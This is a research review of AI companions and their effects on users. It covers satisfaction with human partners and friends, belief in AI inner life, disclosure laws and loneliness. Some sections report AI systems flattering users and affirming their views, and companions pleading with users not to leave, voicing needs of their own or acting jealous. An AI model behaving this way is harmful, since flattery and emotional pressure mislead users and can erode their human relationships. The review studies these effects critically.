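Users in other interviews also made this comparison, which can have quite different results. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One man treated Grok, a general chatbot, as "the perfect model" and measured "imperfect" people against it. He said he now noticed people's bad qualities immediately, which he considered an advantage. Another man wished that a future partner could be "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic.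 One woman's companion played a chief executive with a mansion and a sports car, and for a while she thought it might be easy to find such a man.

Higher expectations also did some of them good. A woman whose former boyfriend never listened realised, after talking to a chatbot, that she wanted someone who did. A man whose girlfriend had disliked him talking to anyone else was confused at first when his AI encouraged it. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, these two may have expected too little, and being harder to satisfy could protect them from another bad relationship. Whether a drop in satisfaction with a partner is harmful therefore depends on whether a reasonable person could meet the new standard.

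For two of the women, the AI seems to have become an alternative to a partner rather than a higher standard for judging one. One now took her troubles to the AI first and had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim". The other said she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family because she had already had an ideal relationship with her companion. Her AI had lowered her expectations of a husband, whereas most people worry that AI companions will raise them.

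Many people are in a position to compare a human partner with an AI one. Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, a report on young American adults, found that 15% of those who are dating, engaged or married regularly talk to a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner.

Friends may be easier to replace than partners. Some participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of intimate relationships with AI, thought AI was more capable of replacing friends. One said it outperformed friends because there was no need to consider its preferences, and others complained that friends were slow to reply or lacked empathy. Three had noticed that they were avoiding other people. But another participant, who had both a human and an AI partner, said the human offered more companionship and the AI "a sense of love". Rusbult's idea would explain the difference, since most people have invested less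 in any one friend than in a partner.

Some participants made predictions rather than describing their own experience. In *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of companions that appear with a virtual body in the user's surroundings, one participant suggested that real relationships could feel "rather flawed" after intimacy with such a companion. Another thought that getting used to an AI that always responds perfectly could make people seem less predictable and harder to deal with.

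### "Like a person but better"

If Maleki's loop were typical, the heaviest users should show it most clearly. For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who used either Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 15 users of each. The title comes from a 42-year-old man who felt more comfortable talking to his Replika than to "most breathing people".

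Fourteen of the 15 Replika users named something their companion provided that people couldn't reliably give them, such as stability or freedom from judgement. One of them, a 43-year-old man, stopped looking for dates as soon as he met his Replika because he felt human partners always come with drawbacks, such as emotional baggage, medical issues or a pet he might be allergic to. But he had already decided romance was unrealistic because he was divorced and had a child to raise, so his Replika may have ended a search he had partly given up.

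Nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed. A 45-year-old man called his Replika "more like a complement than a competition", although he didn't know what he would do if a future partner made him choose. A man who described himself as married to his Replika took her to the park on his phone, and said it wasn't the same as going with a person and holding hands. Apparently, people can find an AI more patient than their friends but still rate it below them for nearly anything physical.

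These interviews suggest that comparison doesn't usually turn heavy users away from people, though it could for some. Users who volunteered to discuss their companion may have wanted to present it as harmless. Many had also been isolated by disability, divorce or a move before they started using one, so they had fewer relationships for it to damage. The survey covered loneliness, mood and personality but not satisfaction with friends or partners, so it can't settle the question.

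### How many teenagers are as satisfied with an AI?

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. According to its *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about one in three find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. FOX 13 News' *31% of teens find AI chats "as satisfying or more satisfying"* (2025) breaks this down into 21% who find them about as satisfying and 10% who find them more satisfying. Education Week (2025) incorrectly reported that about a third found AI more satisfying, roughly three times the 10% in the survey.

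The teenagers' reasons for using companions are the qualities that would make friends look bad by comparison, but few gave any one of these reasons. Seventeen per cent said companions were always available, and 14% said companions don't judge. Twelve per cent were comfortable telling companions things they wouldn't tell a friend or relative.

The newest large survey is less alarming. Gallup and a research laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or a low one. Ratings varied a lot between countries. Almost half of Australians with AI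 friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

Gallup's researchers warned against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friendships, because young people may expect different things from AI and from friends. The 31% figure has the same problem. A teenager who says a chat with an AI is as satisfying as one with a friend may mean that it was good for a chatbot, and one who prefers the AI may never have had good friends. The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a companion were lonelier than the rest, but a single survey can't show whether the loneliness came first.

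Enthusiasm for AI in general also seems limited. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of those users enjoyed it "a lot". The survey covered chatbots of every kind, so it may understate how much some teenagers enjoy a companion app.

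### Three weeks with a flattering AI

Experiments can change the AI and check whether people's view of their friends changes too, which interviews and surveys can't do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans. They compared a sycophantic AI, which agreed with users and supported their views, with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. Both ran on GPT-4o. The researchers had to use a second pass of the model to remove approval from the neutral version's replies, so an ordinary chatbot is probably closer to the sycophantic version. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes separate research in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view.

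When 228 people thought about a personal problem, those who imagined taking it to someone close valued understanding and care much more than those who imagined taking it to an AI (d = 0.77), and also valued recognition of their strengths more (d = 0.64). The two groups did not differ in how much they valued practical information. Another 391 people then talked through a problem with either the flattering or the neutral AI. The flattering AI scored higher on understanding (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), which people in the first study had wanted more from someone close, but no better on information.

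In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their problem with an AI, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the flattering AI, people expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger among people who had named a friend or relative than in the whole sample, which is consistent with some participants' view that AI could replace friends more easily than partners. But nobody went on to have the conversation, so the study can't show whether it would have taken more effort.

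The main test lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people. Some had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI about matters such as relationships and habits, while a control group had none. People who talked to the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7 over the three weeks, against 5.70 for people with the neutral AI (d = 0.20). They spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. They also preferred friends and family to the AI as a source of advice less strongly than the neutral group did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

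Participants did not feel better understood by the AI than by people. They rated people 0.56 points higher than the neutral AI and 0.13 points higher than the flattering AI. Flattery had no significant effect on how well participants felt other people understood them (d = −0.08). So it looks as if participants found their friends as understanding as before but held them to a higher standard, which is what we would expect if their comparison level had risen.

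Ibrahim and colleagues support this reading with a statistical analysis in which the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the size of the gap depends partly on how well people feel their friends understand them. People who feel misunderstood by their friends will also be less satisfied with their company, whatever a chatbot does. This could explain why the gap was linked to satisfaction while feeling understood by the AI, taken alone, was not.

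A flattering AI might also take the user's side in quarrels and so make them think less of the other person. The researchers tested this with another 1,099 people and found that a single conversation with the flattering AI didn't make them blame the other person more, though twelve conversations still might.

The drop is small and was an exploratory result. It is also relative to people who talked to a neutral AI. The researchers measured social satisfaction during the study, but the control group answered only the opening and closing surveys, so it is unclear whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversation raised it. The conversations were all about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A good friend would object to these choices, so they are the cases where an agreeable AI differs most from a friend.

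However, these AIs forgot everything between conversations, which companion apps usually don't. Three weeks is also short compared with the year or two that some of Chen and Hiniker's participants had spent with theirs. The effects could therefore be larger in real use, or fade as the novelty wears off. In the last of the five studies, 500 people briefly tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs. Of these, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. People who could choose their own AI would therefore often end up with the kind that lowered satisfaction.

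### Withdrawal that students imagined

Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria tested whether a chatbot's emotional skill affects how people feel and how connected they are to others. Petrova (2026) reports in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* that they asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and needing to chat with a digital friend. Half read about a bot that replied with deep empathy, and half about one that gave generic answers. Students who read about the empathetic bot expected to feel better but less connected to friends, family and community. How close they felt to the bot mediated both effects.

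In a second experiment, 350 other students imagined either texting a bot or, after watching a video demonstration, having it sit beside them through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. Students who imagined the empathetic bot in the room felt closer to it, and expected it to improve their own state of mind more but also to reduce their connection with others more.

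The title of Petrova (2026), *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, goes far beyond the students' answers. The students predicted how a chatbot would affect them, and their predictions may reflect the common belief that people who confide in machines neglect their friends. None of them talked to the bots in these scenarios or lost touch with a friend. Gupta and her colleagues also collected comments from Replika users, some of whom described neglecting friends. But one comment that Petrova quotes is from a user with hardly any time left to see friends. That person doesn't mention finding friends worse than the bot, and a demanding job or a video game could have left them just as little time.

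The evidence that AI can lower people's satisfaction with other people goes only slightly beyond what a few users report. In one randomised experiment, making an AI more flattering lowered that satisfaction by a small amount. No study here shows that using a companion, rather than not using one, makes people less satisfied with their friends, or that this dissatisfaction sends them back to the AI. Users' accounts of coming to see partners more negatively are believable, and some are disturbing, but they come from small groups whom researchers recruited because they were attached to an AI.

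### Practice for human company

Defenders of companions reply that talking to an AI can prepare people to talk to each other. Some teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey reported using companions to practice conversation. One young woman in Chen and Hiniker's study called her AI relationship "a trial run". Over the summer before university, her companion kept telling her that she was funny and should go and talk to people, and she credits it with many of the friends she then made. Another participant learned to say when she was upset instead of holding it in until she exploded.

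Manoli and colleagues heard similar stories from older users. A 40-year-old woman who rarely left home because of a visible disability wrote a plan with her Replika to text it if she needed help outside, and she went out more. A 50-year-old woman said her Replika had eased her anxiety around people. Some participants in the embodied-companion study, including the one who feared that real people would seem harder to deal with, also expected to become more patient with people or to benefit from rehearsing empathy.

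Like the accounts of damage, these are people's own explanations of changes that may have had other causes. Most people make new friends when they start university, whether or not they get a pep talk first. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, three weeks of flattery didn't make people feel better understood by others or more open to being wrong. But that isn't a fair test of rehearsal, because nobody was trying to practise anything.

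*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review that draws on more than 50 years of research on close relationships, raises a more basic objection. Chatbots can make people feel supported, but they ask very little of their users, who therefore don't learn to negotiate with a partner or give something up for one. An AI can help someone practise starting a conversation, but it is much less useful for practising how to respond when the other person is tired or hurt, or is right in a disagreement. It may even teach a bad habit, since the research described in Scientific American found that advice from a flattering chatbot made people less likely to apologise.

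A 21-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said her companion had asked her to name her feelings and pause before acting on them, and that she had become calmer when relatives lost their temper. She also said she found it harder to comfort other people after so much one-sided reassurance from the companion.

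## Does it matter whether users believe the AI has an inner life?

Attributed inner life is a user's belief that an AI has feelings, experiences or intentions, whether or not the belief is true. A companion's endless patience might mean more to users who hold this belief. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether an AI could feel anything, but researchers can ask users what they believe and can change those beliefs in an experiment.

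The belief matters, but not always in the expected way. People value a sympathetic message less if they think an AI wrote it. They also worry less about what an AI thinks of them, so they find it easier to confide in one. Many users grow attached to a companion they are sure feels nothing, so reminding them of this probably won't weaken the attachment.

### The same words from a person and from an AI

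In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separately varied whether people received a reply from an AI or a person and which source they were told it came from. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. But people felt less heard when they learned that a reply had come from an AI.

These two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which reviews the experiment, people felt equally heard by the AI and by a human stranger when all the labels were accurate. The AI matched the stranger only because it wrote better replies.

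Matan Rubin and Anat Perry of Hebrew University and their colleagues ran a larger set of nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). An AI wrote all the replies, so the writing did not differ, and the researchers labelled some as human and others as AI. People rated the same messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had sent them. This held for short and long replies, different response delays and different language models.

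People also gave lower ratings to a "human" reply if they suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped write it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. They rated the "human" advice as slightly more empathic than the "AI" advice (d = 0.27), and advice with the joint label scored as low as advice with the AI label. So patients may see a doctor who admits to using AI to write a kind letter as no more empathic than an AI.

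The usual explanation is that sympathy means more when someone has chosen to spend time and feeling on it. A clumsy condolence letter can mean more than a card with a good printed verse because the letter writer had to think about the bereaved person. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* explains Rubin and colleagues' results this way, and adds that some participants would rather wait days or weeks for a person's reply than get a chatbot's immediately.

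Two findings support the idea that this belief matters. The gap between the human and AI labels came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, where believing that the writer feels and cares should matter most. In the Snake experiments, a partner's hard work stopped affecting how long people played when they knew the partner was an algorithm.

But it can't be the whole explanation. In the medical experiment, the AI label lowered people's ratings of the advice's reliability and empathy by the same amount (d = 0.28). Advice can be reliable even if the adviser doesn't care about the patient, so some of the effect is probably plain distrust of AI. That distrust could fade as people get used to good advice from AI, while the wish for a reply from someone who cares may not.

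Not every experiment finds a label effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred relationship advice written by an AI to advice written by humans, whatever the label said. They rated the AI's advice higher on overall quality, understanding of the person's feelings and the wish to help. The researchers had expected people to think less of advice they believed an AI had written. However, 288 participants (31%) failed a check of whether they remembered the task, and the researchers suspect that the label made too little impression. Outside an experiment, people may not pay much attention to labels either.

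The review article *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people rate an AI's sympathetic language more highly than a person's, but rate any message lower when they think it came from an AI. They still prefer empathy from people, even when they have to wait for it or have rated the AI's as better.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most experiments assign people to a human or an AI, while in real life people choose. Participants who could choose tended to pick the human, which suggests that people want something from empathy besides well-chosen words. Users of AI companions have made the opposite choice, so they may differ from the people in most of these experiments.

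### Why most people don't want an AI companion

People resist AI companions despite recognising their strengths. In *Why Most Resist AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that people consider them more available and less judgemental than human companions, the same qualities that their makers advertise and their users praise. But people also think an AI is incapable of mutual caring, which they see as part of what a relationship is for.

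If so, making companions more patient or quicker to reply won't win over the people who resist them. Some users also notice that the caring in their relationship isn't mutual. A man whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed called his relationship with an AI "mostly one-sided" because he did most of the talking and told the companion what he wanted. He was partly complaining that she never seemed to want anything herself.

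People who do believe an AI has feelings have less reason to object, so one might expect them to get more out of a companion.

### Do people who see a mind in the AI benefit more?

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, psychologists at Princeton University, have studied this question twice. *Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 regular Replika users, recruited through a Reddit forum, and 135 people in Britain and the United States who didn't use it. The users rated Replika's effect on their social lives from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). Their averages were 5.16 for social interactions, 4.84 for relationships with family and friends, and 5.57 for self-esteem. The non-users imagined having a Replika, and their averages of 3.80 to 4.15 were close to the neutral rating of 4.

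Both groups also rated Replika from 1 to 7 on how humanlike it was, how conscious it was, how able it was to have experiences, and how able it was to act as an agent. The table shows these ratings and how strongly each was associated with the social benefit that people reported or imagined.

| Quality people saw in Replika | Users' average | Non-users' average | Correlation with benefit, users | Correlation with benefit, non-users |
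|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | 4.33 | 2.99 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Consciousness | 4.00 | 3.01 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Experience | 3.60 | 1.96 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Agency | 3.61 | 3.91 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

People who saw more of a mind in Replika thought it did, or would do, more good. Guingrich and Graziano had considered the opposite possibility, that people would find a chatbot more disturbing the more conscious it seemed.

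The users were far from sure that Replika had an inner life, though. On average, they rated its consciousness exactly at the midpoint of the scale and its experience below it. Averages can hide a split between believers and sceptics, but almost none of the users reported any harm, so the sceptics evidently didn't think their disbelief had made Replika bad for them.

How humanlike Replika seemed also appears to have mattered more than how conscious users thought it was. Together the four ratings explained 26% of the variation in reported benefit. Leaving out consciousness or experience barely changed this figure, while leaving out human likeness cut it to 17%. The two qualities are hard to separate, though, because the ratings overlap. The human-likeness scale in Guingrich and Graziano's later trial includes an item on how conscious the chatbot seems.

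The survey can't show that seeing a mind in an AI makes it more helpful. People who get a lot of comfort from a companion may come to believe there is somebody behind it. The users had also chosen Replika and were still on a forum about it, and people it had let down had probably left. The best reason for doubt is the non-users' answers. Most non-users probably knew little about what living with a Replika is like, yet the benefits they imagined were tied to human likeness almost as closely (0.50) as the benefits users reported (0.52). Part of the link may therefore come from a general liking for AI, which leads people to answer every question about it more positively.

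### Three weeks with Replika or a crossword

Guingrich and Graziano acknowledged most of these limits and planned a randomised trial to address them. They theorised that when people see a chatbot as having experiences like their own, they use the same mental habits with it as with people, and what they practise on the chatbot carries over to their human relationships. On this theory, a woman who gets used to snapping at a companion she thinks of as a person might also snap at her sister more often. If she thinks of it as a program, the habit should not carry over.

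Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them to one of two activities for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. One group chatted with Replika about whatever they liked. The other played the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. The researchers checked screenshots to confirm that people had done their activity, and paid a bonus for extra days. The 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games, did their activity an average of 6.6 days a week.

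Using Replika made no significant difference overall to loneliness, to social health (an 18-item questionnaire on friendships, family and belonging) or to how much participants thought their daily activity had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect, but it is better evidence against a large one in either direction.

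The groups did differ on one measure, the desire for social connection. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire after one week (1.95 against 1.46, on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but not at the end. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but their questions asked only whether someone wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and a participant could have wanted these from Replika. The word games could also have caused the gap by taking people's minds off company.

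The researchers then measured anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things, with 22 items on feelings, consciousness, agency and human likeness. People who had a stronger desire for company at the start went on to see more human qualities in Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not (0.03). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that lonely people don't always want to do something about their loneliness.

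People who saw more human qualities in Replika also thought it had affected their social lives more (0.52). A mediation analysis, which estimates how far one factor works through another, put the path from wanting company to seeing human qualities in Replika at 0.54, and the path from there to reported social effects at 0.30. The indirect effect is the product of the two, 0.16, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.33. It accounts for a little over half of the link between wanting company and reporting social effects.

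Guingrich and Graziano present anthropomorphism as the mechanism by which companions affect human relationships, and write that it "may be cause for concern". The evidence for either claim is thin. The more people anthropomorphised Replika, the more positive they said its effects were, so any mechanism here is one that users welcome. The link also appeared only in people's opinions of what Replika had done for them. Anthropomorphism was not significantly associated with how they described their relationships on the social health questionnaire.

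Some participants also attributed human qualities to the word games, and the more they did so, the more they thought the games had affected their social lives (0.33). The games seem unlikely to have changed many friendships, so this link probably arises because some people give higher ratings to whatever they are rating. The link was stronger for Replika, so this habit may not fully explain it there. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to see more or less of a mind in Replika, so the trial can't establish that anthropomorphism had any effect.

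Few participants became attached to Replika. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the games group who had kept playing. The chatbot users were paid to try a companion, so they may have little in common with people who sought one out and used it for years.

Among people who already use AI companions, believing that the companion has an inner life correlates most clearly with attachment to it, and almost as clearly with dependence on it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a study that followed users over time. Those who thought their companion had more agency felt more as if they were in a real social exchange. That feeling was associated with more use, and more use with stronger attachment. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, when participants talked to a plain chatbot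 built for the study. How people saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw the plain chatbot. So some of what people attribute to an AI seems to come from the user, or from habits learned with an earlier AI, rather than from the program they are using.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists several studies with similar results, including one in which people who treated Replika as a person were more likely to use it in problematic ways. Most such findings are correlations. If they hold up, the users who see a companion as most humanlike will say it helps them most and will also find it hardest to leave.

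### Feeling supported by something that doesn't care

Many users don't fit the pattern. Manoli and colleagues found that heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience, which the researchers call "bounded personhood". Some of the users were uneasy about this apparent contradiction. But there are good reasons why someone might doubt that an AI feels anything and still feel better after talking to it.

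Some of what helps in a conversation doesn't depend on who is listening. Putting a worry into words can make it clearer, and a good reply can describe a feeling accurately whether or not anyone shares it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites research in which a 25-minute conversation about emotions benefited people equally whether they believed they were talking to an AI or to a person. This is compatible with the label experiments, in which the AI label mainly made people value expressions of shared feeling and care less, since users who never expected those expressions lose less when they know they are talking to an AI.

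Users can also benefit from doubting that an AI has an inner life. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, argue that people worry about what a human listener thinks of them because a human has feelings and motives. A person may blame them, or remember what they said and use it later. Few people expect an AI to care enough to do that. In two studies with simulated conversations, participants who believed their support came from an AI were less afraid of being judged, and felt better afterwards, than those who believed it came from a human. Both differences appeared whether the human was a colleague or a stranger. A third study found the same with real conversations.

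These studies covered minor upsets, such as a rude remark, and measured wellbeing immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether the relief lasts or extends to serious trouble. They also don't show whether people felt safe because they thought an AI can't judge them or because they thought it doesn't want to. The difference could matter if people come to see AIs as having more motives.

Users describe the same relief. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said of talking to an AI, "You don't worry that it might think badly of you." Others were glad they could share their problems without burdening their friends. A woman in Guingrich and Graziano's survey who was recovering from sexual trauma valued Replika partly because, she wrote, it "has no ulterior motives" and didn't pressure her the way another person would.

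People who believe an AI feels nothing value its sympathy less but feel safer confiding in it. Which effect matters more probably depends on what they need. A man who has gambled away his savings may mostly want to tell someone who won't despise him. A widow may want somebody to be sorry that her husband is dead, and an AI can't give her that, however tactful it is, if she thinks it feels nothing.

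Even well-informed users waver in their disbelief. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people who know that a chatbot is a program and still attribute intentions to it, the habit that Nass described. The Lausanne student who felt some competition with Alex, while insisting that there was nothing behind its steps, was in much the same position.

Companions can make it hard for users to keep treating them as programs. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said that their companions often expressed needs of their own, and one woman's constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. It could feel unnatural when a companion suddenly turned the conversation to its own needs, but users still found themselves comforting it.

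Disbelief in an AI's inner life may do the most harm to users' sense of being known, which is different from feeling supported. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them, and so creates no meaningful connection, "because, in the end, there's nothing there". He may be overstating this, given how attached some users are. But a weaker version of his claim could explain why, in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a supportive chatbot did no more for students than a one-sentence diary.

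In interviews and forum posts, the discomfort often comes from being reminded that other people are absent. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it seemed to mean that there was no one else. A Replika user in the 2023 survey said the companion helped them remember what human contact is like, and that this was sometimes painful for the same reason. Neither complained about the quality of the conversation, and a better one might have hurt more.

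People can also grieve for a companion they know isn't human. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the case of someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year, during a lonely and stressful time. After an update, the companion became more distant. The user recognised that it wasn't human but still felt rejected, grieved for it and eventually stopped using it.

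Similar reactions have followed changes that affected many people at once. In 2023, Replika's owner, Luka, removed sexual content from the app after Italy objected that children might see it. Guingrich and Graziano report that for some users the change felt like a real break-up. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that the company temporarily restored it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which analyses 3,930 Reddit posts, describes guilt, grief and distress among teenagers who knew that their companion was artificial.

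This makes sense if people grieve for what they had rather than for what they thought it was. The user in that first case lost a daily conversation, a shared history and a tone of voice, all of which had existed. Forum posts can't show how common such grief is, because people who aren't upset by an update rarely write about it.

### Reminding people that they are talking to an AI

Some lawmakers have assumed that users would be safer if they remembered that they were talking to an AI. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion services to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice where a reasonable person might otherwise think the companion was human. When a service knows that a user is a minor, it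 must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, and every three hours it must remind them of this and suggest a break.

Other states are following. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills across the United States this year, 16 of which became law.

Disclosure rules like California's for adults have a gap. Tech Policy Press points out that a duty to disclose may lapse once it is obvious that the companion isn't human, and some argue that this exempts ChatGPT from the European Union's disclosure rule. Someone who chooses the name and personality of a companion on Character.AI can hardly think it is a person, so the people with the strongest attachments may never see a notice.

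New York's rule avoids that gap, but it assumes that a reminder tells people something useful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the closest test of this assumption, though it studied persuasion rather than attachment. In the trial, 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some first saw a label identifying it as an AI, some saw a disclosure that it intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of the control group correctly said that they had been talking to a chatbot, and nearly 30% of them falsely remembered seeing a label.

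As the paper's title reports, disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. The difference may be that people hadn't already worked out what the chatbot was trying to do. If the same holds for companions, telling users "this is not a human" would change little, but telling them that a companion's pleas not to leave help keep customers might change more. Nobody seems to have tested the second message on people attached to a companion.

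The main critics of reminders are Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University, who published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument that the evidence doesn't support the idea that people get attached because they forget what they are talking to. Users in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a chatbot and get attached anyway.

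They also think reminders could backfire. People confide in a chatbot partly because they know it won't judge them or gossip, and people tend to feel closer to whoever they confide in. So a reminder that no human is listening might encourage a user to say more, and strengthen the attachment the law is meant to weaken.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry more about isolated people. Laestadius says it may be worse for someone who already feels alone to hear that the one thing that makes them feel supported isn't human. The two refer to the "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from an AI and are saddened by knowing it isn't human. They warn that in the most extreme cases, being reminded of this could contribute to suicidal thoughts by suggesting that the companion exists somewhere the user can't reach. They mention a young person who died by suicide and whose last message expressed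 a wish to join a chatbot.

This argument is inferred from other findings, and no one has tested it directly. Its early steps are plausible. Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments support the claim that people feel safer with a listener they think can't judge them, although the experiments measured fear and mood, not attachment. The suicide warning has much less evidence behind it, since one message can't show that a reminder would have made things worse or that its absence would have helped. The warning is still a reason to be careful about interrupting someone in distress with a standard notice, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo ask researchers to find out when services should send reminders and when they should pause them.

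Even if people value sympathy less when they think it comes from an AI, reminding them every three hours may not make a companion less absorbing. Participants in the label experiments usually learned something from the label, because they could have believed that a person had written the reply, whereas Replika users have known since downloading the app that they are talking to an AI. Reminders are probably most useful to people who are unsure, such as young children or adults whose conversations have led them into delusions about the AI, but none of these experiments included either group.

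Changing how the AI behaves may do more than changing what users read about it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's internals to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Signs of attachment were strongest at a moderate setting, not the maximum. People who felt more distress at parting from the AI were more likely to want AI companionship in future (coefficient 0.50), and this link was stronger when the AI was more relationship-seeking.

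Relationship-seeking behaviour did not affect every measure. At the end, participants could give up some of their own time to say goodbye to the AI, and on average they were no more likely to do so after a relationship-seeking version than after one that avoided closeness. More people than expected said goodbye to the coldest version. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* nonetheless recommends working on how companions behave. It says they should be honest about not being human and never act jealous, needy or abandoned when a teenager logs off.

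## Does an AI companion relieve loneliness as well as another person does?

Many users turn to an AI companion because they are lonely, meaning that they have less social contact than they want. In studies that measure loneliness straight after a chat, an AI seems to ease it about as much as a stranger does. But in a two-week trial, only the students who texted another person became less lonely.

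### Fifteen minutes with an AI or a stranger

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School became interested in loneliness after Replika's investors told him that the app reduced it, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. He and his colleagues tested that claim in several experiments, one of which included a human partner (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*).

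In April 2023, researchers paid online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with Jessie, a talkative and cheerful companion built on OpenAI's GPT-3, knowing it was an AI. Others chatted with Jessie after the researchers had told them it was a person. A third group chatted with another participant, and the rest either watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. Before and after, everyone rated statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale, with higher scores meaning more loneliness.

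| Activity | People | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
| Chat with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| Chat with an AI believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 |

The AI and the human partner each reduced loneliness by about 7 points, but the groups were too small to show that they were equally effective. The published test statistics imply that the person could have been as much as 7 points better than the AI or 6 points worse, differences about as large as the reduction itself.

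The groups also started up to 11 points apart, although the researchers had assigned people mostly at random. One likely reason is that they excluded 305 of the 601 workers for failing comprehension questions, usually because of one confusing question about the order of the tasks. The results held when they included those people. People who believed Jessie was a person improved most, but they had also been the loneliest and had more room to improve. Only 37% of the people told that Jessie was a person believed it, and the researchers left out the rest, so this is a poor test of whether believing in a human partner matters.

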